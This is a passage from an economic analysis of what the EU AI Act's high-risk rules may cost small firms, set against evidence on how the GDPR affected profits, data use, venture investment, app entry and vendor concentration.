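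Voss (2022) used the €400,000 estimate to argue that an average SME would lose 40% of its profits, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%. But €10 million is the upper limit for a small enterprise, and most SMEs are far smaller. The 40% loss would also apply only to the first year, after which the €71,400 for upkeep would take about 7% of the same profit.

Later sources repeated the figures without their conditions. The study contributed to this by giving the cost in its conclusion as roughly 17% of "total AI investment cost" without mentioning that this applies to regulated systems and ignores business as usual. DataGuidance then ran the headline *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. SQ Magazine gives about €52,000 a year for one high-risk system, which appears to be the €29,277 plus the €23,000 assessment, a cost that the study does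 not treat as annual. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* credits a figure of €319,000 to an industry statement, but the figure is identical to the study's upper figure for a firm of 50 and may come from the study.

### The official figures applied to three firms

The gap between the official figures matters most for the smallest firms. Suppose three firms each sell one high-risk system. One has 8 staff and revenue of €800,000, another has 50 staff and €6 million, and the third has 5,000 staff and €1 billion. The table shows what each would spend in the first year, with the share of revenue in brackets.

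| Firm | Has a quality system, low | Has a quality system, high | No quality system, low | No quality system, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 staff | €6,000 (0.8%) | €195,000 (24%) | €181,000 (23%) | €278,000 (35%) |
| 50 staff | €6,000 (0.1%) | €232,000 (3.9%) | €222,000 (3.7%) | €348,000 (5.8%) |
| 5,000 staff | €6,000 (under 0.001%) | €275,000 (0.03%) | €270,000 (0.03%) | €431,000 (0.04%) |

For a firm with a quality system, the low figure is the Commission's €6,000, and the high figure is the study's full €29,277 plus its upper estimate for upgrading, auditing and maintaining the system. For a firm without one, the low figure is €6,000 plus the study's lower estimate for a new system, and the high figure is €29,277 plus the upper estimate for a new system.

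The costs vary with staff numbers because Renda and colleagues treated about half of the set-up and initial audit costs as fixed and let the rest grow with headcount. Their formula stops at 100 employees, so the table shows the largest firm's costs at that level. If the costs kept rising in a straight line, the large firm without a quality system would pay up to €8.5 million, which is still only 0.9% of its revenue.

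For the eight-person firm, the official figures range from under 1% of revenue to more than a third. If the firm sells a CV-screening tool, even the low estimate of €181,000 for a firm without a quality system is too high, because it includes about €46,000 for outside audits and reviews that the Act does not require for this use. It also includes a full-time compliance employee, whom a firm of eight is unlikely to hire. If a founder did the work one day a week, the first-year cost would be about €85,000, or 11% of revenue. This estimate is probably a better guide for such a firm than either extreme, although it depends on one expert's figures from another industry.

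Intellera (2022), an Italian consultancy, built scenarios for an SME with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue, again starting from the 2021 study. The most expensive came to about €4 million, or 17% of revenue, which suggests that Intellera applied the study's ratio for one product to the firm's whole turnover. Another came to €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists four scenarios in its summary, including a variant that costs €229,444. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about the same hypothetical company, so they are not independent evidence of what SMEs will pay.

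Developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, have a separate set of duties. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost them between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model. The non-profit deliberately chose high-cost assumptions: five people working full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. The percentage is still far below 17% because these models cost so much to build. The comparison is loose, since the duties differ, but it fits the theory that a fixed cost takes a smaller share of a larger project's budget.

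### What assessors charge

Assessors' fees are one of the few costs with published prices. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for AI Act assessments by BSI, a large certification group that in October 2025 was still waiting to be designated as a notified body under the Act. BSI charges a non-refundable application fee of €6,535 for a firm with up to ten sites. Assessing the quality management system costs €2,390 a day, and assessing the technical documentation, data sets and models costs €4,356 a day for at least three days. BSI also charges an annual management fee starting at €2,720.

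The Commission expected a documentation review to cost €3,000–7,500, but BSI's three-day minimum comes to €13,068. The 2021 study used a rate of €400 an hour for document review, taken from the fees of notified bodies that certify medical devices. BSI's daily rate works out at about €545 an hour.

Smaller clients get a discount of 20% (micro), 15% (small) or 10% (medium). If the assessor needs three days for the quality system and three for the documentation, a large firm would pay about €29,500 in the first year and the eight-person firm about €23,600. Even with the discount, the bill is 2.9% of the small firm's revenue, compared with 0.003% for the large firm. BSI sets the number of days partly by the number of staff and the maturity of the quality system, so a small firm may need fewer days, or more if its paperwork is not in order.

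Experience with medical devices suggests that the cheaper form of assessment may be hard to get. Specialists told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies seldom examine software product by product, because exhaustive testing is practically impossible and an assessor could face legal consequences for missing a dangerous fault. Assessors prefer to audit the firm's quality system and review its documents, so a small firm that needed outside assessment might have to choose the route with the high set-up cost. Many software-only companies were already paying to certify a quality system for the first time because of the newer medical-device rules.

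Waiting for an assessor also costs money. The study mentions a French security certificate that takes about three months and a Dutch one that takes up to two, but it does not estimate the cost of delay. If the eight-person firm got half its revenue from the new product, three months without sales of that product would cost it €100,000. The study also predicts that a shortage of qualified notified bodies will push up fees in the first years. A self-assessed CV tool faces neither the delay nor the higher fees.

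### What companies said about the costs

During the preparation of the Act, Renda and colleagues analysed 408 position papers from the Commission's public consultation. Of the papers from business, 17% mentioned compliance costs and 13% mentioned administrative burdens, while up to 74% mentioned neither. This is weak evidence that most firms were unconcerned, because respondents chose their own topics and no company yet knew which products the law would cover.

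The team asked about costs directly in its workshops, but very few people answered. The eleven written responses on conformity assessment came from participants with an interest in the subject. Five of them preferred auditing the whole quality system to examining each product, because software changes often. Established companies can take that view more easily, since most already have such a system. The upfront cost could be a barrier to entry for newcomers, according to the study.

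Trade associations give higher estimates and explain them less. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. The 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025 is also €3.3 billion, but its estimate for the EU is €726 million. The match may be a coincidence. DIGITALEUROPE also reports that its members' compliance costs have risen by 13% in six years, but this figure covers all regulation.

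Companies that hope for a lighter law have a reason to exaggerate when they report their own costs, though they may also underestimate costs they have not yet faced. The AI specialists who thought €32 an hour was too low were probably right about their own salaries, and the team was probably right that these specialists did not represent the whole EU. To settle such points, a survey would have to collect time records from firms that had finished the work and ask what they would have done without the law.

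### What the models assume about who pays

None of these estimates measures who ultimately bears the cost. Renda and colleagues assumed a competitive market in which developers just break even, and in which developers, deployers and end users eventually share the cost equally. They then divided the total among sectors according to each sector's size and use of AI, which assigned 23% of the EU cost in 2025 to manufacturing and 6% to education. These percentages follow from the assumptions, so they cannot show whether a public university will pay more for software or build less of its own.

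Annexes published by the UK government criticise the study for estimating only the total cost of compliance and leaving out higher consumer prices, market uncertainty and any disproportionate effect on SMEs. The study does estimate a smaller firm's compliance costs, but it does not model whether that firm would raise its prices or leave the market. According to the study, competition should make the difference between small and large firms "very small" in the long term, relative to their investment, but it does not show how competition would reduce a fixed cost.

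The estimates contain even less about poorer countries. The study's global figure of €1.6–3.3 billion for 2025 applies the EU's average wage and rules to AI systems worldwide, so it doesn't show what compliance would cost an exporter in Nairobi or a country that copies the law.

The study's own items give a rough estimate for the exporter. At €6 an hour instead of €32, the labour and extra staff for one system would cost about €4,500 instead of €23,800. If security testing and data still cost €5,500, the total would be about €10,000, which is a third of the European cost even though the wage is less than a fifth of the European one. The fraction would be higher for a product that needs outside assessment, because a foreign firm would have to pay European prices for the audits and reviews. In Cobbaert's example of a firm with 100 employees, the initial audits and reviews alone cost at least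 €68,100.

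## How the GDPR changed firms' costs and profits

The GDPR, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, has applied long enough to affect company accounts, but measuring its effect still requires an estimate of what those accounts would have looked like without it.

Most researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose the average profit margin of European software firms rose from 8% to 9% after the GDPR took effect, while that of similar US firms rose from 8% to 11%. European margins rose by one percentage point and US margins by three, so the method would estimate that the law left European margins two points lower than they would have been without it.

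This assumes that without the law both groups would have gained the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The GDPR also covers US firms that serve European customers, so using them as the comparison group understates the law's cost. If complying cost the US firms in the example one point of margin, they would have reached 12% without the law, and the true effect on the European firms would be minus three points.

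### Profits and sales

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared firms by how much their industry sold to the EU. They used a commercial database of firms that file patents, with complete accounts for 392,379 of them between 2011 and 2020. The database does not show where each firm sells, so they used 2010 trade tables to calculate the share of its output that each industry in each country sold to the EU. Every software firm in a country therefore got the same exposure score, even if it had no European customers. The comparison group consisted of firms in less exposed industries, which could still be subject to the law.

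After 2018, profits fell by about 8% and sales by 2% at the average level of exposure. The profit result held in several checks, including controls for European demand. The sales result was only weakly significant and disappeared in some of the same checks.

The 8% estimate is probably too high. At the average level of exposure, an industry sold 6.5% of its output to the EU. If those sales were as profitable as the rest, an 8% loss would be more than all the profit they brought in, and many firms would have done better to leave the European market. Chen and colleagues also estimated the loss using a start date of 2016 instead of 2018, and it grew to about 10%. They argue that firms were already preparing, because the EU passed the law in April 2016. But the UK voted to leave the EU two months later, and annual accounts make it hard to separate the effects of the two events.

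The published version, by Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, has much smaller headline figures:

| | Chen and colleagues | Frey and Presidente |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 392,379, about 5% of them in the EU | 276,638, none in the EU |
| Countries | 61 | 31 |
| Industries | All sectors | Technology, manufacturing and mining |
| Measure of exposure | All sales to the EU | Sales to EU households |
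| Control for worldwide industry trends | No | Yes |
| Profits, all firms | Down 8% | No significant change |
| Profits, technology | Down for small firms, no significant change for large ones | Down 2.1% |
| Sales | Down 2% | No significant change |

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 8% applies to a firm with average exposure, while the 2.1% is the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure varies among firms. This difference cannot explain why the effect on the full sample disappeared.

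Leaving out EU firms does not explain the difference either, because when Chen and colleagues did so in 2022, the estimated loss grew. The most likely causes are the new measure of exposure and the control for worldwide industry trends. The new measure is based on sales to households, so it leaves out transactions such as steel sold to a carmaker, which involve little personal data. If industries that supply European businesses did badly in 2018 for other reasons, the first version would have counted that as an effect of the GDPR. The later version is more reliable, although Frey and Presidente still do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. The bank Citi funded both versions.

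The later version also gives some evidence on who paid. Technology firms' profits fell while their sales held steady, which fits the theory that owners absorb a fixed cost at first. Non-recurring expenses rose by about a fifth and staff costs by about 10%, but operating expenses, which normally include staff costs, did not change. These results are hard to reconcile, and they come from different subsets of firms because many firms do not report every item.

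EU suppliers of digital services seem to have passed some of their higher costs on to customers. Firms in industries that bought more from these suppliers also lost profits, by about 2.2% on the same scale. Frey and Presidente attribute these losses to the passed-on costs, but they had no data on prices.

The loss may have been temporary. It first appears in 2017, when firms were preparing, and is no longer statistically significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente infer that most of the costs were one-off. But only about 5% of their observations come from 2019 and almost none from 2020, so the loss may have faded or there may be too few observations to detect it.

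In *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, Koski and Valmari (2020) made a simpler comparison between European and US companies, using accounts from 2014 to 2018. The profit margins of data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of their US counterparts. For a firm with revenue of €1 million that would otherwise have had a 10% margin, that is €17,000 to €34,000 a year, or about a sixth to a third of its profit.

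These losses look much larger than 2.1%, but Koski and Valmari studied only the most affected type of firm in the most expensive year. The study's main weakness is that it has results only for 2018, and the law did not take effect until late May of that year. Anything else that helped US firms more than European ones that year would appear in the results as a cost of the GDPR.

### Storage and computing

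*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud provider's monthly records of how much data 37,304 firms stored and how much computing they bought. It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry that used only US ones and had started with similar cloud use. This excludes most firms that operate on both continents, so the comparison group is cleaner than in the profit studies, but the results do not apply to multinationals.

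Data storage and computing followed similar trends at the European and US firms until the law took effect. Two years later, the European firms stored 26% less data than the US firms and used 15% less computing.

The GDPR tells firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and deleting useless files costs little, so storing less data is not a cost in itself. Demirer and colleagues instead inferred the cost of the change from the firms' choices. In their model, a firm combines data and computing to produce information, such as a sales forecast, and then combines that information with labour, buildings and machines. When data becomes more expensive, the firm uses less of it relative to computing.

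Firms cannot easily replace data with computing. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that a 10% rise in the relative cost of data lowers the ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%, so even a modest fall in that ratio suggests a large rise in the cost of data. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive. Their February 2026 revision raises the estimate to 22%, with 28% for software firms, 20% for other services and 15% for manufacturers.

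Total production costs rose far less, by between 0.1% and 0.6%, because most firms spend little on information, and data accounts for only about 23% of the cost of producing it. Computing accounts for the rest. Making data 22% more expensive therefore raised the cost of information by only about 4%. If information made up 4% of a firm's costs, this would add 0.16% to the total, which is the estimate for services. The estimate is 0.08% for manufacturing and 0.62% for software. Across all EU firms in the industries studied, the increase comes to €18.1 billion a year.

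These percentages leave out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary. A firm pays that salary however much data it stores, so it has no reason to store less because of it, and a method that infers costs from storage cannot detect the expense. The figure of 0.1% to 0.6% therefore covers only part of the cost of the GDPR and is a poor guide to the cost of writing a technical file.

The records also come from one provider, so a firm that seems to have cut its storage may have moved it to another provider or to its own servers. The results were similar when Demirer and colleagues excluded firms with several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which seldom own servers. One of the four authors works at Microsoft Research.

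### Small firms and large ones

All these researchers found signs that smaller firms were hit harder, but the gap is often narrower than their summaries suggest.

Chen and colleagues counted a firm as small if it had fewer than 500 employees, twice the EU's limit for an SME. Across all industries, their regression results imply that profits fell by 8.5% in small firms and 7.9% in large ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider among technology firms, where small firms lost about 12% and large ones nearly 5%, though the estimate for large firms was too imprecise to show whether companies such as Google and Facebook lost profits. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, the team described the loss among small technology firms as double the overall average, but it was about one and a half times the average in their regression table.

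The later version of Frey and Presidente's paper gives less clear evidence that small firms lost more. They found no difference between small and large firms when they measured size by sales. When they measured it by staff, small firms lost about two percentage points more, and when they measured it by assets, only the small firms had a significant loss. They defined "small" as below the national average in a database where large firms are heavily over-represented, and they advise caution about the result. In their abstract, they nevertheless state that smaller companies bore the main burden.

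Koski and Valmari report the sharpest contrast between small and large firms. Data-intensive European SMEs did worst, large firms somewhat better, and very large firms no worse than their US counterparts. But they note that very large US firms usually have European customers and so had to comply too. Small US firms with only local customers did not have to. The comparison therefore captures most of the cost for small European firms but may capture very little of it for the largest. Some of the contrast would appear even if the GDPR had cut every firm's profit by the same share.

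Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out firms that operate in both regions. They found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms. In the first version of their study, the increase was 25% for the smallest firms and 20% on average, according to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*. Data is such a small expense that a gap of that size would add only about 0.04% to a typical service firm's total costs. Any serious disadvantage for small firms would have to come from the fixed costs that this method leaves out.

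The ten-person company with a CV-screening tool would not be typical of the firms in either large data set. It probably has no patents, so it would not appear in the profit data that Chen and colleagues used. It might appear in the cloud records, but only if it was a steady customer of that provider before the law took effect.

### What firms reported spending

In the best-known survey figures, GDPR compliance costs $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. Walsh quotes both figures, as do Demirer and colleagues. Jiménez Hernández attributes them in a set of slides to two sources, the consultancy Accenture and an annual report by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and the accounting firm EY. The $70 million is Accenture's figure for the largest firms, so the $1.7 million presumably comes from the IAPP-EY report.

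The range takes its low end from one survey and its high end from another, so it cannot show how costs grow with firm size. Other averages cited by Demirer and colleagues run from $3 million to $13.2 million, depending on which firms took part. Companies that employ a privacy professional are also more likely than others to answer an IAPP survey.

The lower figure, $1.7 million, is not believable for an ordinary small firm. It is roughly eight times the €174,000 in value that the European Commission estimates an average SME adds in a year. The surveys show that large organisations with privacy departments spent millions, but they are not evidence of what a typical SME paid or what share of revenue compliance took from firms of different sizes.

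*Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) puts initial costs at $550,000 for smaller companies and $3 million for medium-sized ones, without naming a source, and adds 20% to 30% of that each year for upkeep. It also reports that the 500 largest US companies spent $15.8 million each on preparation, but the source dates from 2017, before the GDPR applied, so at least part of that sum was a forecast. Its more useful evidence is that privacy budgets in the IAPP's surveys rose by about 75% between 2019 and 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most costs were one-off, although California's privacy law also took effect in that period.

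Amazon funded their report, which they published with the law firm Clifford Chance. Its new evidence comes from interviews with six people: three lawyers at large companies, one person who handles government affairs for a medium-sized advertising technology firm, and two who run small companies, one of which sells GDPR compliance services. The interviewers told these people that many academic studies considered the law likely to harm SMEs before asking whether SMEs had faced substantial financial challenges, which makes agreement more likely. Interviews with six people chosen for their expertise also cannot show how common any experience is.

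Even so, the interviewees disagreed about small firms. One said that SMEs cannot spare the money for compliance but can adapt more easily because their structures are simpler. Another argued that the burden depends on how much a business relies on data, not on its size, and warned that lighter rules for small firms would discourage them from growing. Several said that interpreting the law cost more than changing their computer systems. The founder of an early-stage company called legal fees the biggest barrier.

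Two of them also said that many small firms do not comply. One had found almost no privacy infrastructure in small companies that his employer was thinking of buying. Their claim is plausible because fines can be small. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published GDPR fines and found that a quarter were below €2,000, less than many firms would pay a lawyer for advice. If non-compliance is common, the profit studies understate what full compliance would cost a small firm, because they average firms that complied with firms that did not.

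### The French regulator's objections

In *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic conference, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, argues that research on the law's costs gives a one-sided picture. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has a stake in how those costs are judged, as Amazon does. The regulator accepts that the costs were substantial and that large firms complied more easily, but it thinks industry sometimes exaggerates the burden.

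CNIL's first complaint is that most studies cover online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than other industries do, so applying their results to manufacturers or traditional services would overstate the cost. This objection is fair for studies of web traffic and advertising revenue, but weaker for the profit and cloud studies, which include manufacturers. Frey and Presidente later found a significant loss only in technology, which supports CNIL's point. CNIL cites their 2.1% figure as evidence that the costs were modest, but it describes the figure as a loss among technology firms in the EU, whereas the main estimate excludes EU firms.

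CNIL also points out that the GDPR affects the comparison groups, because firms and governments outside Europe have adopted similar rules. But this makes the estimated costs too low, which weakens the case that researchers have exaggerated them.

It also argues that weak enforcement and high compliance costs cannot exist in the same country at the same time, but they can if some firms comply fully and others hardly at all, as the interviewees in Decarolis and Firullo's report described. A small firm that follows the rules then bears the full cost while competing with firms that have not paid it.

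CNIL's strongest point is that few researchers have tried to measure the GDPR's benefits. A firm that secures its customer records may avoid a data breach, but its accounts have no entry for the loss this prevented. Spending surveys leave out such benefits, while profit figures include those the firm itself gained during the period studied. But breaches are rare, so two years of accounts would miss most of the savings.

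Profit figures also leave out benefits to others, such as customers who avoid having their data stolen. CNIL cites a 2021 estimate that UK consumers would value greater control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. Such estimates usually come from asking people what they would pay, and Decarolis and Firullo note that the answers vary widely with the type of data and how the question is asked.

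## How the GDPR changed market entry and concentration

Studies of profits use the accounts of existing companies, so they miss firms that closed because of the GDPR or never started. In theory, much of the harm from a new fixed cost falls on such firms, because a newcomer needs more customers to break even. Economists have looked for evidence of this harm in venture capital deals, app stores and the outside services that websites use.

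### Investment in young firms

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared monthly venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU and the US between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to US deals. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. For firms up to three years old, the drop was 30.3%, according to a press release from INFORMS, which published the research (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021).

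Most of these percentages measure a gap between two regions, so they overstate Europe's loss if investors moved money from one to the other. Suppose each region has 100 deals a month and investors shift ten of them from Europe to the US. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 18% fewer than the US (90 compared with 110). Jia and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared the EU with other countries, including Canada, Israel and India, so a shift to the US probably explains only part of the result.

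The timing also points to the GDPR. Firms that sell to consumers, and so tend to hold more personal data, were already losing deals after the EU passed the law in 2016, while firms that sell to businesses lost them only once it applied.

The drop was largest in the first six months, and part of it continued into 2019, when the data end. Later work suggests a milder effect. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21%. Deals by EU investors fell by about 13%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. US investors also became more willing to join a deal behind a European lead investor, which replaced some of the lost money. According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary by NBER, the US research bureau that issued the paper, US investment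 fell by about $1.6 billion a year, though the drop shrank over time.

The clearest finding is therefore that distant investors pulled back. Uncertainty may have mattered as much as cost. In 2018 nobody knew exactly what regulators would accept, and many of the large platforms that start-ups depend on announced their compliance plans only around the deadline. A local investor could judge these risks more easily than one in California. The unfinished technical standards for the AI Act create similar uncertainty.

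Jia and colleagues warned in 2021 that a country relying heavily on foreign investors may lose more venture capital when it tightens its data rules. Many poorer countries with young software industries fit that description, but the researchers were extrapolating from Europe.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked which apps Google's Play Store offered each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, 4.1 million in all. The number available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. Exits rose from an average of about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

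Few people would have noticed the departures, because the apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not (29.7% against 15.6%). An app may have a good reason to ask for a user's location, so asking for it does not prove poor privacy practice. Still, the objection that the lost apps were little used or intrusive is largely correct for the apps that left.

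The GDPR may not have caused most of the app exits from Google's store. Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Oxford, pointed out in *Response* that Google was removing outdated apps at the time, on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. It had announced minimum technical requirements for apps in December 2017. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million had gone by the end of April. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

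Janßen and colleagues found that 42.1% of apps from EU developers had left the store within a year of the law. In six countries chosen because their culture or language differs from the EU's, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The team took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google explains it more simply. The law certainly caused some departures, since one in seven of the 650 German developers who answered the team's survey had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

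The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because new releases also halved on Apple's store, from roughly 200,000 a quarter, and Google's clean-up cannot explain that. On both stores, the decline began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but a maturing market would have produced the same pattern. Janßen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they found no part of the world unaffected by the GDPR to use as a comparison.

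Entry also fell among apps that requested no sensitive permissions, so poor privacy practice does not explain the decline either. About 50% of new apps requested at least one sensitive permission before the law, and about 44% did afterwards. Combined with the 47.2% fall in all new apps, these shares imply that new apps requesting a sensitive permission fell by about 54% and those requesting none fell by about 41%.

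### How missing apps become a welfare loss

The missing apps matter to users only if some of them would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues found that usage of new apps fell by 45.3% relative to the number of Android users, nearly as much as the number of new apps fell. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the failures, and usage would have fallen little. The finding suggests that developers could not predict success, so the lost apps would have been about as useful as the ones that appeared.

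The next step was to estimate how readily users replace one app with another. The team measured this with a number, σ, which is 1 if apps are perfect substitutes and lower if each offers something of its own. Their estimate was 0.36. They then took the apps available before the GDPR, removed 47.2% of them at random and calculated the change in consumer surplus, which is the value that users get beyond what they pay. Under these assumptions, their formula is close to

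S ∝ N^(1−σ)

where S is consumer surplus and N is the number of apps. With 52.8% of the apps left, S falls to about 0.528^0.64, or 66% of its former level. The full model gives a loss of 32%.

Nobody has observed this loss. It would arrive only when newer, smaller generations of apps had replaced everything launched before the law, and a tenth of the apps in the sample were almost four years old or more. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

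| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| 47.2% fewer apps, success is pure luck, σ = 0.36 | 32% |
| Only a third fewer apps | about 20% |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% |
| Apps are closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |

Partial prediction is probably more realistic than pure luck. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, less than the total number of new apps did, so developers seem to have had some idea of what would succeed. In every row but the second, the whole decline in new apps is attributed to the GDPR, which is doubtful.

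The model also leaves out the value of better privacy. Janßen and colleagues put the loss from missing apps at $28.74 per user a year and the benefit of fewer sensitive permissions at $1.13 to $11.25. But they have little confidence in their dollar estimate of consumer surplus, and counting permissions leaves out other benefits, such as safer data storage.

### Foreign apps in the European charts

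Foreign apps gained ground in Europe after the GDPR took effect in 2018, the opposite of what would be expected if EU rules weighed most on outsiders. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation*, followed Apple's daily charts of the top 30 free apps in 155 countries from March 2017 to April 2019. In the average country under the GDPR, the number of European apps in the chart fell from 9.42 to 7.74, while foreign apps rose from 18.52 to 20.47. The team could not identify the home country of the rest. After allowing for trends in other countries, they estimated that about 7% of the places, or two in thirty, had passed from European to foreign apps.

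Li and colleagues think European users became less wary of foreign apps once every app had to follow the same privacy rules. They found little support for explanations based on compliance costs. If compliance work had made European apps worse, those apps should also have fallen in charts outside Europe, but they did not. If the law had kept out newcomers and small publishers, the leading apps should have become older and their publishers larger. Neither happened, and new apps entered the European charts more often than before. *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* also found more upheaval among free apps after the GDPR, but less among paid ones.

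It is plausible that the GDPR reassured users, but the evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues could not directly measure whether users' worries about privacy had changed. Foreign apps gained most in categories that collect a lot of data, as one would expect if users had become less worried. But European apps lost most in categories that collect little data, where users already had less to worry about.

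Much of the gain went to apps from the US and China. Foreign apps still gained when Li and colleagues excluded those two countries, but the paper does not break down the remaining gain by country. Spread evenly over the 149 non-EU countries in the data, the gain is 0.05 percentage points each, less than a fiftieth of one place in a 30-app chart. A few countries may have made real gains while the others made none.

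The top-30 app charts are good evidence against the claim that foreign firms as a group lose most from EU rules. But a top-30 app is unusually successful, and its publisher can probably afford a lawyer. The charts therefore provide almost no evidence about a small developer in Nairobi, whose app is unlikely to reach them.

### Websites and their vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. These services often receive personal data, so a site can reduce its legal risk by using fewer of them. The GDPR's effect on vendor use was unusually easy to see because a visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) reports scans of more than 27,000 popular sites, repeated 14 times between May and December 2018 through a connection that appeared to come from France.

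Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. To find out whether large or small vendors lost more, the team used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one vendor's percentage share of all the links between sites and vendors. Ten vendors with equal shares give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. If every vendor loses the same proportion of its clients, the shares and the index stay the same.

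The index rose from 146 to 171, or by 17%. Both values are very low, partly because the calculation pools services that do not compete with one another, such as advertising exchanges and video hosts. The results for separate services are more informative:

| Service | Vendors per site, after one week | Concentration, after one week | Vendors per site, December 2018 | Concentration, December 2018 |
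|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14% | +17% | 0% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | −6% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | +5% | −2% |
| Visitor measurement | −11% | +6% | −2% | 0% |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −3% | −4% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the initial increase in concentration. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, while concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%. Both companies lost clients, but their competitors lost proportionally more. Johnson and colleagues report that Peukert and colleagues (2022) also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role. Peukert's team measured what sites loaded for US visitors, whom the GDPR does not protect, so their result depends on websites having changed their practices for everyone.

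When a site had used both Google's advertising platform, the market leader, and a competitor, and then dropped one, it kept Google in 98.9% of cases. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the large vendors may have had better products or offered better legal compliance, but they could not separate the two explanations with their data. Convenience is an unlikely reason, because sites had to do extra work to keep Google or Facebook, neither of which had joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent.

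By December 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, although advertising remained more concentrated. The recovery may partly reflect an existing trend, because vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law and would probably have kept growing without it. Weak enforcement may also have encouraged sites to add vendors again, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use fell and concentration rose again around two later events, the launch of a revised consent system in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Large vendors may therefore regain their advantage whenever sites expect regulators to act.

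### Which effects would carry over to AI rules

The fixed cost of compliance is the most direct reason for large suppliers to gain. Janßen and colleagues found that apps launched after the GDPR had more users on average, as would be expected if fixed costs led developers to give up on apps with modest prospects. But part of this rise may reflect lost advertising income, an effect that would not carry over to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

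The fixed cost would carry over to AI regulation, possibly in a stronger form, because the ten-person company with a CV-screening tool must finish its technical file and conformity assessment before its first sale. Since it assesses itself, it could also skip the work and hope no regulator notices, as some firms appear to have done under the GDPR. The effect on entry will therefore depend partly on enforcement.

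Customers' preference for established suppliers can hurt a small firm even if compliance costs it nothing. A website owner who cannot check how a vendor handles data may keep the best-known one. Employers could do the same when they buy AI systems, because they have their own legal duties and depend on the provider's instructions to meet them. A small vendor could then pay for full compliance and still lose the contract.

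Under the AI Act, a small vendor's compliant high-risk systems carry a CE mark. Website vendors had no such mark in 2018. If buyers trust it, the mark could help an unknown company, as common privacy rules may have helped foreign apps. But vendors of CV-screening tools assess their own compliance, so a cautious employer may give the mark little weight.

Campbell and colleagues' model relies on known brands getting consent more easily, with consumers taking the trouble to consent only on a large, general website. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of a similar effect among vendors, since concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a known consent tool and on sites without one. Another survey of popular EU sites found that none listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so visitors had little opportunity to favour familiar names. This does not refute the model, which is about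 how consumers choose websites rather than how websites choose vendors.

Consent is unlikely to matter much under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which require employers to inform applicants but not to get their agreement. Well-known brands would have an advantage mainly where an AI company also needs consent under the GDPR, for example to collect personal data for training.

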